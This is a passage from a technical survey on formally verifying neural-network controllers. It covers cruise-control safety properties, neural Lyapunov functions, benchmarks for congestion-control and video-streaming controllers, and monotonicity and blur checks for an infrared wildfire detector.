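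A stronger requirement would compare the two cars' stopping distances. If the lead car can brake at 8 metres per second squared and the follower at 6, then from 30 metres per second the lead car stops in 56.25 metres and the follower in 75. The follower needs a gap of 18.75 metres, plus 15 metres if its brakes take half a second to act, or about 34 metres in all. The contest's 52 metres would be enough in this case. Even this requirement would not cover a car that cuts in from the next lane, because the gap can suddenly become too short for any controller to stop in time.

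### Safe cars that go nowhere

A follower that always brakes satisfies both requirements. In the contest's scenario, the gap grows as the follower falls behind, and the required distance shrinks to 10 metres as the follower slows to a stop. Teuber and colleagues point out that constant full braking is safe in their model too. They rely on training for aims such as comfort and keeping up with traffic, which the verifier does not check, so verification would also succeed for a network that had learned only to brake.

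Ruling out such a controller requires a separate performance property, such as the follower coming within 0.5 metres per second of its set speed within 20 seconds whenever the road ahead is clear. The reach half of Akinwande and colleagues' definition, which requires every trajectory to arrive in a goal set, can express this. The goal must depend on the traffic, because the follower cannot hold 30 metres per second behind a car travelling at a steady 25. It should instead settle at 25 with a gap slightly above 45 metres. Proving that it settles there and stays usually requires a Lyapunov function, which the next section covers.

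Performance can also depend on more than two cars. *A Nonlinear CTH-Based Adaptive Cruise Controller With Safety and String Stability Guarantees* (2026) studies a controller defined by an explicit formula rather than a neural network, and treats string stability and collision avoidance as separate properties. A line of cars is string stable if a disturbance does not grow as it passes from one car to the next. If every car brakes 10 per cent harder than the one ahead, the twentieth car brakes about six times as hard as the first. Gentle braking at the front may then force an emergency stop at the back, even if each pair of cars keeps a safe distance.

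## Proving that a learned controller stabilises a system

A controller stabilises a system at a target state if the system stays close to the target after any small push and returns to it over time. Typical targets are an upright pendulum, a hovering drone and a vehicle on its planned path. A controller can keep a system safe without stabilising it. For example, a car that always brakes never hits the car ahead, but it never settles at its set speed. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system converges to the target.

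A Lyapunov function proves convergence through conditions on single steps. It is a function V of the state that meets four conditions in a region around the target:

- V is zero at the target.
- V is positive everywhere else.
- V falls at every step, except at the target itself.
- No trajectory that starts in the region leaves it.

V behaves like the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl, where friction reduces the energy until the ball rests at the bottom. For systems that move continuously, the third condition is that V's rate of change is negative. As with the braking condition for cruise control, the resulting proof holds for any length of time.

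### A one-dimensional example

Let the next state be 1.2x + u. Without control, x grows by 20 per cent at every step. The controller asks for u = −0.7x, but the motor can only deliver values between −0.5 and 0.5. Two ReLUs are enough to write this controller as a network:

u = ReLU(0.5 − 0.7x) − ReLU(−0.7x − 0.5) − 0.5.

Take V = x². While |x| is below about 0.71, the motor can deliver the controller's command, so the next state is 0.5x and V falls to a quarter of its value. For larger positive x, u stays at −0.5 and the next state is 1.2x − 0.5, which is smaller than x only if x < 2.5. Negative values behave symmetrically, so V falls exactly when 0 < |x| < 2.5.

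At x = 2.5, the motor's strongest pull cancels the growth and the state stays where it is. From x = 2.6, the state moves to 2.62 and keeps growing. The motor and the plant set this boundary, and a better network would not help because u is already at its limit.

Real machines have similar boundaries. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) stabilised a pendulum whose motor delivers at most a third of the torque gravity exerts when the pendulum is horizontal, so the motor cannot hold it still more than about 19 degrees from upright.

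Many proofs also require a minimum speed of convergence, such as V falling by at least 10 per cent per step. In the example, this requirement would shrink the provable region from |x| < 2.5 to about |x| < 1.99, because V falls too slowly near the boundary.

### Keeping trajectories inside the region

V can fall while the system leaves the area the verifier has checked. Suppose it has proved that V = x1² + 100·x2² falls everywhere in the square where both variables lie between −1 and 1. A step from (0.9, 0.9) to (1.5, 0.5) reduces V from about 82 to 27, but it ends outside the square, where V may rise again.

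The older remedy is to claim only the largest set of the form V < c that fits inside the square. A trajectory cannot leave such a set without V rising. Yang and colleagues prove a larger region by checking that every state in the box satisfies at least one of two conditions:

- V is at least ρ, so the state is outside the claimed region.
- V falls by the required fraction, and the next state is still in the box.

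The claimed region is then the part of the box where V is less than ρ. In Yang and colleagues' example, each step brings a two-variable state 10 per cent closer to the target. The older method proves stability for a circle inside the square box, and theirs proves it for the whole square, which is 27 per cent larger. With six variables, their region is about 12 times larger.

A barrier certificate proves that a system never reaches an unsafe state, but unlike a Lyapunov function, it doesn't prove that the system settles. It is a function B that is at most zero at every starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and never changes from at most zero to positive in one step. If states with |x| > 2 are unsafe in the example, B = |x| − 2 is a barrier certificate when the system starts in the safe range. The same function works for the controller u = −0.2x, although that controller leaves x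 where it started.

A Lyapunov function does not guarantee safety by itself. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020) point out in *Neural Lyapunov Control* that a system may travel a long way before it returns to its target. Proving safety also requires showing that the region trajectories cannot leave contains no unsafe states.

### Training the controller and V together

For most nonlinear systems, nobody knows a suitable Lyapunov function V in advance, so researchers train one together with the controller. They search for states where the pair violates the Lyapunov conditions, add those states to the training data, and train again. When the search finds no more violations, a verifier checks the whole region.

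Chang and colleagues used dReal, a solver for nonlinear arithmetic, to search for violations and to give the final proof. dReal either proves that no violation exists or returns a state that violates a slightly loosened condition. Some of these states satisfy the original condition, but adding them to the training data does no harm. In most of this work, only V was a neural network. The controllers were almost always linear, and training started from a standard linear design.

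They tested the method on four systems with two to six state variables, and reported regions of attraction three to six times larger than those of the linear design. For the two hardest, a ducted fan and a two-link balancing robot, they slightly relaxed the conditions to avoid numerical problems in dReal. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports a more serious fault, which is that the controller's output at the target was not the one needed to hold the system there. The target was therefore not a resting point, so the claim of convergence was unsound.

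Yang and colleagues avoid this fault by construction. They subtract the network's output at the target and add the command that holds the system there. They build V in a similar way, so that it is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. They then need to verify only that V falls and that the system stays inside the box. They also replace dReal in the training loop with a fast gradient search, like the one that found difficult sparse signals for the compressed-sensing networks, and run α,β-CROWN only after training.

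This made it possible to verify controllers that do not see the full state. In one test, a drone moving in a vertical plane measures distances along six lidar rays, and a second network, called an observer, estimates the drone's state from those distances. The verifier has to cover every combination of true state and estimation error, which together are described by eight numbers. The proof allows for a wrong initial estimate but not for noise in the lidar readings.

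### Regions and verification times

A training search removes violations at individual states, but the verifier's bounds over the surrounding boxes can remain too loose for a quick proof. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) therefore trains on the bounds. The method divides the state space into boxes, bounds the worst violation in each, and adjusts both networks to reduce that bound. During training, it also splits boxes that remain unproved.

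For the lidar drone, the number of boxes grew from 44,032 to about 20 million in two hours of training, and by the end the bounds already proved 94 per cent of them. α,β-CROWN finished the proof in 0.8 hours when it started from these boxes, but had not finished after 12 hours when it started from the undivided state space.

Li and colleagues aimed for larger regions instead. They trained V to approach 1 at the edge of the true region of attraction, which would be at |x| = 2.5 in the one-dimensional example. Their training data mixed states where V is low with states where it is close to 1. Random sampling works badly because the region can be a tiny part of the space. For a pole balanced on a cart, the region filled less than 1 per cent of the final training box, and controllers trained on random samples failed even in simulation.

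The table gives the volume of each region and the verification time for those that were formally proved. Volumes combine units such as metres and radians, so they can be compared only within a row. Yang and colleagues' volumes come from Shi and colleagues' comparison.

| System (variables) | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, weaker motor (2) | 187; 25 s | 458; 2.2 s | 1,169; 3.9 s |
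| Path tracking, tighter steering limit (2) | 10.5; 34 s | 14.0; 3.6 s | 73.8; 3.7 s |
| Pole on a cart (4) | – | 1.35; 2.7 s | 306; 21 hours |
| Vertical take-off aircraft (6) | – | 47; 16 s | 19,100; tested only |
| Drone in a vertical plane (6) | 3.3; 1.1 hours | 54; 49 s | 6.6 million; tested only |
| The same drone with lidar (8) | 0.0000000067; 8.9 hours | 0.0000011; 0.8 hours | – |

The largest regions in the table are unproven. For the six-variable systems, Li and colleagues searched for violations and found none. For a 12-variable drone moving in three dimensions, longer searches still found violations, although more than a million simulated flights all converged. Their systems also move continuously, which makes verification harder because the verifier must bound products of V's slopes and the plant's speeds. Even so, α,β-CROWN was between 30 and 10,000 times faster than dReal on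 the two-variable systems, and dReal returned no result for the pole on a cart.

Comparing regions by volume also exaggerates progress when there are many variables. Shi and colleagues' region for the lidar drone has 164 times the volume of the earlier one, but making a region about 1.9 times wider in each of eight directions would give the same ratio. Their region still fills only about 0.1 per cent of the box they searched.

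A small region may offer no practical protection, because a gust of wind can push a drone out of it, and the proof then no longer applies. Training can satisfy the conditions trivially by making V large almost everywhere, which shrinks the region to almost nothing. Shi and colleagues therefore add a penalty whenever too few sampled states lie inside the region.

More recent work changes the form of V or the way the verifier checks it. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, use a V made of flat pieces, the kind a ReLU network produces. Their program lists all the pieces in parallel, more than 150 times faster than competing tools, and checks the conditions on each. They also prove that verifying such a V is co-NP-complete, so it is as hard in the worst case as verifying ReLU networks in general. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control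 Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses networks that make V positive by design, and enlarges the proved region after training without changing the networks. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) tightens the verifier's bounds by limiting how sharply the networks can curve.

### The gap around the target

Many proofs leave out a small neighbourhood of the target. V must still fall there, but the fall shrinks as the state approaches the target. At x = 0.001 in the one-dimensional example, V falls by less than a millionth, so a bound that is loose by a millionth cannot confirm the fall. If V is an ordinary network, its value at the target may not be exactly zero, which makes small violations unavoidable. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) proves that a suitable network exists however small the neighbourhood,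 but in practice verification may require a larger one.

For the pendulum, Chang and colleagues exclude a ball whose radius is 0.2 by their formula. This ball includes a pendulum at rest about 11 degrees from upright, yet they call the disturbances inside it physically insignificant.

The gap can also hide a fault like the one Li and colleagues found. Suppose the controller in the example has a small constant error, so that u = −0.7x + 0.05 near the target. The system then settles at 0.1 instead of 0. V still falls whenever |x| > 0.1, so a check that leaves out the states with |x| ≤ 0.1 misses the error.

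Li and colleagues exclude an inner set of states, where V is at most c1, and prove that V decreases in the ring between c1 and a larger value c2. They also prove that no trajectory leaves through the edge of the box. Every trajectory that starts with V at most c2 therefore enters the inner set and stays there. This works for continuous motion, because a trajectory cannot leave the inner set without crossing the ring, but a system that moves in discrete steps might jump over a thin ring. For the six-variable drone, Li and colleagues used a very thin ring. Verification took 58 hours and proved only that the drone stays in the inner set.

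*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) shows how to express the ring condition for a verifier. For every state in the box, V must be below c1, above c2, or falling.

A separate argument can close the gap, because smooth systems are almost linear near the target. In the one-dimensional example, the next state there is exactly 0.5x, so the system converges. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) combines a local check of this kind with a dReal proof for the surrounding states. Together, they guarantee that a magnet's controller holds an iron ball at a chosen height.

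### Two competition benchmarks

The main verification competition has a benchmark for each kind of certificate. In lsnc_relu, which the α,β-CROWN team proposed, the verifier must show that V decreases within randomly chosen rings around the target of a drone modelled with six variables. The controller and V come from Shi and colleagues' training method. Ladner and colleagues report 80 instances, with a total time limit of 0.6 hours. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 68 and refuted the other 12. No other tool proved any, though NNV found nine of the counterexamples and PyRAT eight. The network has only 275 parameters, so splitting the problem well appears to matter more here than network size.

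The other benchmark, cersyve, concerns barrier-like certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. Each network combines a certificate, a controller, the plant and the safety limits. The verifier must prove, over the whole bounded state space, that every state the certificate classes as safe respects the limits and is followed by a state also classed as safe.

In 2026, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Vibecheck settled all 12 instances, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. Each task includes a certificate from initial training and a version that its designers trained further, so the six certificates that failed are probably the initial versions. SuperSimple, the basic tool without splitting, also found all six counterexamples but proved none of the other instances.

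In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the α,β-CROWN team describes a method that makes splitting more efficient by discarding the parts of a box it has already settled. The method more than halved both the problem size and the running time when verifying neural Lyapunov functions.

### When the plant differs from the model

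The lsnc_relu benchmark represents the drone with a small neural network trained to imitate the drone's equations of motion. This lets verifiers that handle only ReLUs take part, but a proof applies to the network rather than the equations. The competition report does not specify how closely the two match, and the equations are also only a model of a real drone.

A small error in the model can make a proof's guarantee fail for some starting states. Suppose the true plant in the one-dimensional example is 1.3x + u instead of 1.2x + u. The motor can cancel the growth only up to |x| = 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67. The proof for the original model covers every start up to 2.5, but a system that starts at 2 moves to 2.1, then to 2.23, and keeps growing.

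A proof can allow for such errors if their size has a known limit. If the next state may differ from the model's prediction by up to 0.05 in either direction, V is certain to fall only when |x| is between 0.1 and 2.25. The guaranteed region becomes smaller, and the proof can show only that the system settles to within about 0.1 of the target, rather than exactly at it.

When no model of the plant exists, *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* trains one network to predict the plant's motion and derives bounds on the prediction error, which the proof takes into account. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) addresses plants whose properties change, such as a drone carrying different loads. It trains the controller and V over a range of plant parameters as well as states. The controller's commands depend on those parameters, so it needs their current values.

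## Controllers for internet traffic and video streaming

Engineers can model a car or a drone from known physics, but no comparable equations describe an internet connection. Its capacity depends on the route and on other people's traffic, which a sender cannot see and which can change at any moment. Failures are also milder, since a bad decision slows a download or freezes a video instead of causing a crash. Researchers therefore check whether these controllers react sensibly to recent measurements, and assume very little about how the connection will respond.

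### Aurora and Pensieve

Aurora decides how fast a computer sends data, a task known as congestion control. If senders transmit more than a link can carry, packets of data queue up and some are lost. After each interval, Aurora measures three numbers:

- The latency gradient shows whether the packets' travel time is rising or falling.
- The latency ratio is the current travel time divided by the lowest one so far.
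- The sending ratio is the number of packets sent divided by the number that arrive.

The neural network receives these three numbers for each of the last ten intervals, 30 inputs in all, and returns one number a. The sending rate is not an input. The sender multiplies its rate by 1 + αa when a is positive and divides it by 1 − αa when a is negative, where α is a constant (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*).

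Pensieve chooses the quality of a streamed video. Before each four-second segment downloads, it picks one of six bitrates from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second. Its 25 inputs include the speeds and download times of the last eight segments and the amount of video in the viewer's buffer. On a link of 1,000 kilobits per second, a segment takes 1.2 seconds to download at the lowest quality and 17.2 seconds at the highest. If the buffer held only four seconds of video, choosing the highest quality would freeze the picture for about 13 seconds.

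### Copying the network k times

*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) presents whiRL, a tool that checks such controllers over several decisions in a row. It uses bounded model checking, which searches for a violation of a property within a fixed number of steps, k. The tool makes k copies of the neural network, links their inputs, and uses a verifier to search for a k-step run that violates the property.

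The links between copies replace a model of the connection. If Aurora's input held only two measurements, the first copy might receive (m1, m2), the second (m2, m3) and the third (m3, m4). The measurements that neighbouring copies share must match, but the verifier may choose each new measurement freely within the limits of the property. Ten copies of the real Aurora contain 480 ReLUs but have only 57 independent input numbers instead of 300, because neighbouring copies share nine of their ten measurements.

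A single bad decision refutes a safety property, which forbids bad decisions at any step. A liveness property requires a good decision eventually, so refuting it takes an endless run without one. To find such a run in k steps, whiRL looks for a cycle, in which the inputs return to an earlier state with no good decision on the way. The simplest cycle occurs when the connection never changes. All ten measurements are then identical, so the next input is the same as the last and Aurora repeats its decision for ever.

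### What whiRL found in Aurora

Eliyahu and colleagues replaced Aurora's smooth activation functions with ReLUs, which their verifier could handle, and retrained it to similar performance. They called conditions excellent if, in all ten intervals, the latency gradient was between −0.01 and 0.01, the latency ratio was at most 1.01 and the sending ratio was exactly 1. Poor conditions had the same latency limits but a sending ratio of at least 2, so at least half the packets were not arriving. Links with little buffer space can produce this combination because they drop packets instead of delaying them.

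*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) later extended the tool to also prove liveness properties.

| Conditions | Requirement | Eliyahu and colleagues | Amir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Rate eventually changes | No violation up to k = 10 | – |
| Excellent | Rate eventually rises | Violated at k = 2 | Proved with k = 2 |
| Poor | Rate falls at once | Violated at k = 1 | – |
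| Poor | Rate eventually falls | No violation up to k = 8, then out of time | Proved with k = 5 |

In the most serious violation, a sender keeps lowering its rate despite excellent network conditions until it reaches the minimum and stays there. This could plausibly happen on a real link, because sending less rarely makes conditions worse, so nothing would prompt the sender to raise its rate again. The requirement that the rate eventually changes does not catch this fault, because lowering the rate counts as a change.

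Finding no violation up to k = 8 does not rule out a longer one. Amir and colleagues did so with k-induction. Their verifier looks for k bad decisions in a row, starting from any input, and does not require them to form a cycle. If there are none, an endless run of bad decisions is impossible, because it would contain k in a row. The proof for poor conditions took about 4.5 hours. It shows that Aurora lowers its rate at least once in any five consecutive decisions while conditions stay poor, but it does not restrict the other four. A sender that repeatedly made four increases of 10 per cent and then one cut of 1 per cent would satisfy the property while its rate grew by 45 per cent every five decisions.

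The two papers contradict each other on whether the rate eventually rises in excellent conditions. The cycle that Eliyahu and colleagues found can repeat to produce any number of consecutive bad decisions, whereas the later proof rules out even two in a row. The results cannot both be true of the same network with the same thresholds. Amir and colleagues say only that the earlier tool could not verify the property. Perhaps they used a differently trained network.

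### What it found in Pensieve

Because videos have a finite length, Eliyahu and colleagues gave Pensieve's properties a time limit. One property is that Pensieve should not stream the whole video at the lowest quality when every segment downloads faster than it plays. The tool found violations for every k from 2 to 8, in videos of 12 to 36 seconds. In each violation, Pensieve chose the lowest quality for every segment after the first, although its inputs indicated that it could have chosen a higher one.

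However, the written condition is too weak to guarantee that a violation is a mistake. A lowest-quality segment that takes 3.9 seconds to download also counts as fast. At that speed, a segment at the next quality up would take almost ten seconds, so the controller would be right to stay at the lowest quality.

The opposite requirement is that Pensieve should not keep choosing a higher quality when downloads are slow and the buffer is nearly empty. Eliyahu and colleagues found no violation for k up to 8. They suspect that Pensieve learned to meet this requirement but not the other because its training reward heavily penalised frozen video.

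Amir and colleagues report a proof of this requirement, but their formal version rules out only the highest of the six qualities. Pensieve could choose 2,850 kilobits per second on a failing link and still satisfy it. The proof also assumes a fixed download time for the past segments, and covers times from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1. The time is fixed because speed is size divided by time, which is not linear when both vary.

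### Wider ranges of inputs

Zangooei and colleagues object that checks like these cover isolated points chosen by an expert. The criticism applies more to the Pensieve properties than to the Aurora ones, which cover ranges, though narrow ones. Their own tool, diffRL, compares two runs of the same controller on slightly different inputs. One property requires that a small rise in measured speed not make Pensieve choose a much lower quality. The tool separately checks six forbidden pairs of choices, all of them drops of three or more levels. A drop from 4,300 to 1,850 kilobits per second is only two levels, so it is allowed.

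With ten minutes per question, two verifiers settled most of the questions when each input could vary over the middle 60 or 80 per cent of its range, but left many undecided over the full ranges. The test varies 19 inputs and holds fixed the other six, which describe the available qualities. Allowing each of the 19 to vary over 80 per cent of its range covers only 1.4 per cent of their possible combinations. A few violations remained at the end of training, and further training made the controller unsafe on some questions where it had been proved safe.

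Halving the width of Pensieve's layers hardly changed its training reward but reduced the number of undecided verification questions by about 45 per cent. About 60 per cent of the questions answered for the wider network were settled by only one of the two verifiers, Gurobi or α,β-CROWN.

The main verification competition has a benchmark called NN4Sys for neural networks used in computer systems, including Pensieve. Kaulen and colleagues list α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, CORA and nnenum among the 2025 entrants. Under the 2026 rules described by Ladner and colleagues, a tool earns ten points for each proof or valid counterexample. A high score therefore shows that a tool can answer the questions, even if the controllers behave badly.

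### Training a controller to meet its properties

A pass-or-fail result from a verifier gives the designer little guidance on how to train a better controller. In *C3*, Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) turned the verifier's result into a score that the controller could learn from. They started from Orca, a learned controller that adjusts an ordinary congestion control program called Cubic. Cubic calculates a congestion window, which limits how much data can be in transit at once, and Orca's neural network multiplies it by a factor between 1/4 and 4.

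In one test, Cubic proposed a window above 100 to fill an almost idle link, but Orca kept pushing it below 50. The researchers therefore required the following, with queueing delay scaled to run from 0 to 1:

- If all recent delays are at least 0.75, the window must not grow.
- If all recent delays are at most 0.25, the window must not shrink.

At every training step, interval bound propagation computes a range containing every change the controller could make to the window for such delays. The score is the share of that range that the property allows. For example, if the window must not shrink and the range is −2 to 6, the score is 6/8, or 0.75. Training maximises a weighted average of this score, with a weight of 0.25, and Orca's usual reward. When Orca trained on its usual reward alone, the score fell as the reward rose, so ordinary training was making the controller less likely to satisfy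 the property.

The new controller still did not satisfy the property everywhere. The verifier certified it on 50 to 66 per cent of time steps for high delays and 62 to 71 per cent for low ones, between 1.8 and 6.5 times as often as Orca. Some of the remaining steps may also be safe, because interval bounds are loose. Each certificate covers a range of delays but fixes the other inputs, such as speed and packet loss, at their measured values for that step. The paper's later title, *Canopy: Property-Driven Learning for Congestion Control*, fits these results better than the original, which included the phrase "formal certificates".

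Yang and colleagues tested the controllers on 18 artificial and four recorded patterns of link capacity. The new controller's 95th-percentile delay was 7 to 38 per cent lower than Orca's on links with small buffers, and 29 to 78 per cent lower on links with large ones. With small buffers, it used slightly more of the available capacity on average than Orca, but with large buffers and highly variable capacity it used 7.5 per cent less. Some capacity went unused because the controller waited for the queue to drain below the low-delay threshold before speeding up.

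Raising the weight on the verifier's score from 0.25 to 0.75 cut delays by another 42 per cent and the use of capacity by 10.1 per cent. Training also ran at about a fifth of the speed of Orca's.

A separate version was trained to ignore small measurement errors. Adding 5 per cent noise to the measured delay reduced its use of capacity by at most 2 per cent, compared with up to 18 per cent for Orca.

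### Thresholds, impossible histories and fairness

None of these thresholds follows from the task, and Eliyahu and colleagues call their choice of constants "fairly ad hoc". For example, if 40 per cent of packets are lost, the sending ratio is about 1.67, so conditions do not count as poor and Aurora may speed up without violating any property. A latency 2 per cent above the minimum does not count as excellent.

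Amir and colleagues search for one of these numbers instead of fixing it in advance. They repeatedly halve a range of sending ratios to find the level above which Aurora always slows down. They also trained several copies of Aurora, which earned similar rewards but failed under different conditions. Some failed only when the highest past sending ratio was at least twice the lowest, while others failed once the ratios exceeded a fixed level.

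A violation may also depend on a history that no real connection produces. For example, the definition of excellent conditions allows latency to rise in all ten intervals while staying exactly at its minimum. For Pensieve, separate ranges for speed and download time allow 4,000 kilobits per second to be paired with 15 seconds, which implies a segment more than three times the size of the largest available. Zangooei and colleagues suggest excluding such histories when they appear in a counterexample, but this may also remove rare but real cases, as may discarding flawed runway pictures.

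Good service also depends on how a sender affects other users, which these properties don't cover. Suppose two Aurora senders share a link, one sending at 9 megabits per second and the other at 1. If they measure the same latencies and losses, their networks give the same output and both rates change by the same factor. The split stays at nine to one, even if both senders satisfy every property in the table. A fairness property would need to cover at least two senders and include some model of the link they share.

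### Defects that simple checks found

Such checks are useful because a controller can fail even very lenient ones. DeepRM, a learned scheduler that Amir and colleagues also examined, assigns computing jobs to a cluster or waits until there is room. They proved that whenever its queue holds five identical jobs, either all small or all large, it ranks starting job number two above waiting, even if the cluster is full. The proof showed that earlier counterexamples, which had looked like isolated mistakes, were part of this general pattern.

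Zangooei and colleagues found a similar fault in CMARS, which divides radio capacity among groups of mobile users. With almost no traffic, changing the inputs by at most 0.001 raised one group's allocation from 3 units to 29, nearly all the capacity available, which is too large a jump under any reasonable threshold.

Eliyahu and colleagues warn that their results apply to modified and retrained versions of the systems, and that some of the originals have hand-written rules that override bad decisions. Their checks can still show where such rules are needed. They tested Aurora throughout its seven training episodes. It satisfied two of the four properties after the first episode and never satisfied the other two, so more training of the same kind was unlikely to help, and the designer would have to change the reward or add a rule.

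## A wildfire detector: stronger signals and sensor blur

Researchers themselves had to choose many of the thresholds for internet controllers. A company that builds a product can instead base its requirements on what customers need and how the sensor behaves. The veriFIRE project, a collaboration between the Israeli defence company Elbit Systems and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, does this for an airborne system that detects wildfires with an infrared sensor.

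The project's early paper, *veriFIRE* (2022), described a requirement called consistency: if the system detects a fire, it should still detect that fire when it burns more strongly. Elbit's clients wanted this and cared little about local robustness. In June 2026, the team published verification results for consistency and for a new requirement about sensor blur.

### The detector and its input

The system contains two neural networks, and the results concern the one that decides whether a small piece of an image shows a fire. Its input is two infrared frames of 25 by 25 pixels each, or 1,250 numbers in total. Three rounds of convolution and pooling reduce these to 64 numbers, and two fully connected layers turn them into a single confidence score. The network has 92,481 parameters, and the team notes that industrial models are often larger. The system counts a fire as detected when the confidence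 reaches a threshold τ.

Each test takes a recorded background b and adds a fire signal t to the second frame only. Multiplying t by a number s changes the fire's strength. If a pixel has a background value of 0.30 and a fire signal of 0.20, its value is 0.50 at s = 1 and 0.70 at s = 2. The fire's pattern stays the same, whereas a real fire usually spreads as it gets stronger.

### Confidence in a growing fire

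With f as the detector, the intensity property is

f(b + s·t) ≥ f(b + t) for every s from 1 to 2.

The confidence must never fall below its starting value while the signal doubles. This is weaker than full monotonicity, which would require that the confidence never falls at all:

f(b + s′·t) ≥ f(b + s·t) whenever 1 ≤ s ≤ s′ ≤ 2.

Neither property involves the threshold. The table compares them with the requirement that an alarm, once on, stays on. It uses a threshold of 0.5 and three invented confidence curves, with straight lines between the listed points.

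| Confidence at s = 1, 1.25, 1.5, 1.75, 2 | Never below its start | Never falls | Alarm stays on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.90, 0.65, 0.85, 0.70 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0.95, 0.92, 0.94, 0.96, 0.97 | No | No | Yes |
| 0.40, 0.70, 0.45, 0.60, 0.80 | Yes | No | No |

The curve that starts at 0.60 passes the team's check even though it drops from 0.90 to 0.65. The curve that starts at 0.95 fails because of a 0.03 dip that would never turn the alarm off. The curve that starts at 0.40 passes, but its alarm turns on at a signal strength of about 1.08 and turns off again before 1.5.

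If the detector already recognises the fire at s = 1, the team's property guarantees that the alarm stays on up to s = 2, because the confidence cannot drop below its starting value, which is above the threshold. The property gives no such guarantee for a fire that is too faint to detect at s = 1. Repeating the check from s = 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75 would catch the large drops in the table, but could still miss a rise and fall in confidence between two of those starting points.

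### Why the check starts from a fixed point

The team computes f(b + t) before verification starts, so the property only compares the network's output with a known number. Full monotonicity compares two outputs that can both vary. The standard language for verifiers could not express this comparison directly until Roy and colleagues extended it.

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that checking full monotonicity for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete, the same worst-case difficulty as checking ordinary ranges of inputs and outputs. An existing range checker can therefore decide it without modification, once someone has translated the problem into a form the checker accepts.

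Another approach is to check the sign of the network's slope. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) does this for each linear piece of the network, which also shows where monotonicity fails. This looks practical for a ReLU detector with s as its only input, because the pieces are consecutive intervals between 1 and 2. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) uses optimisation to check the slopes over the whole input domain. It also trains networks with a growing penalty on slopes of the wrong sign until they pass the check.

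Checks that start from a fixed input are common in industry. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark from the aerospace company Collins, in which networks estimate the remaining life of a mechanical component. Its monotonicity properties cover shifts of 5 to 20 per cent from a recorded input.

### Results for fire intensity

To verify the property, the team puts one extra layer in front of the detector. The layer receives s and computes b + s·t, with the fire pattern t as its weights and the background b as its constants. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, therefore searches a line between two images instead of a 1,250-dimensional space. Each pair of background and fire pattern needs its own layer and proof.

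α,β-CROWN settled all 2,011 queries, each within five minutes on a single processor. It proved the property for 1,134 backgrounds (56 per cent) and found a counterexample for the other 877 (44 per cent). Proofs took 237 seconds on average and counterexamples 212.

The property allows no tolerance, and its two sides are equal at s = 1, so even a tiny dip in confidence just above that point counts as a violation. The 44 per cent failure rate is therefore not the rate at which the system loses a growing fire. The team does not report how far the confidence fell or how often it crossed the threshold. Running the detector on the 877 counterexamples would show which of them silence the alarm, but a harmless counterexample would not rule out a more serious dip elsewhere on the same line.

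Checking directly that the confidence stays above τ would answer the operational question. This property could also be easier to prove for fires whose confidence starts well above τ, because the verifier's lower bound could be loose and still exceed τ.

Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues (2024), in *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning*, study a network that estimates an aircraft's braking distance. Instead of only counting monotonicity violations, they compute lower and upper bounds on the share of the input space where monotonicity fails. A similar figure for the fire detector would be informative, but it would need to be reported with the size of the drop. In the table, for example, the curve that starts at 0.95 is below its starting value for 62.5 per cent of the range, but never by more than 0.03.

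### Sensor blur as four numbers

A sensor's optics spread the heat from a small, distant fire over several pixels. The pattern depends on where the fire falls on the pixel grid and on how strongly that particular sensor blurs. If the blur is bell-shaped with a standard deviation of half a pixel, a fire at the centre of a pixel puts about 47 per cent of its signal into that pixel. The same fire at a corner where four pixels meet puts only about 23 per cent into each, so the brightest pixel is about half as bright.

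The blur property covers four quantities:

- x and y, the position of the fire, each between −0.5 and 0.5;
- σ, the amount of blur, which depends on how the sensor was manufactured;
- I, the intensity of the fire.

If P(x, y, σ, I) is the patch of 5 by 5 pixels that such a fire produces, the detector must satisfy

f(b + P(x, y, σ, I)) ≥ τ for every allowed x, y, σ and I,

where the patch is added at the centre of the second frame. Unlike the intensity property, this one requires detection itself, so every violation is a missed fire in the model. The ranges for σ and I are confidential, which means outsiders cannot judge how faint or how blurred the most difficult fires are.

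The sensor's manufacturer supplied a formula for the blur, but it contains nonlinear operations that verifiers do not handle well. The team therefore trained a second network, with 18,521 parameters, to approximate it. This network takes the four numbers and returns the 25 pixel values of the patch. A fixed layer then adds the patch to the background and passes the result to the detector. The second network resembles the image generator in the taxiing proofs, but it approximates a known formula instead of learning from camera pictures, and its four inputs all have a physical meaning.

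### Simpler models of blur

Most earlier work on blur concerns whole photographs. *DeepCert* (2021) describes blur as a weighted average of neighbouring pixels, whose weights form a small grid called a kernel. It tested classifiers on blurred pictures but did not verify them against blur. A method from 2022 covered every kernel of a given size by letting each pixel vary independently between the lowest and highest values nearby. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025) tried that method on their test networks in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, and it proved no properties.

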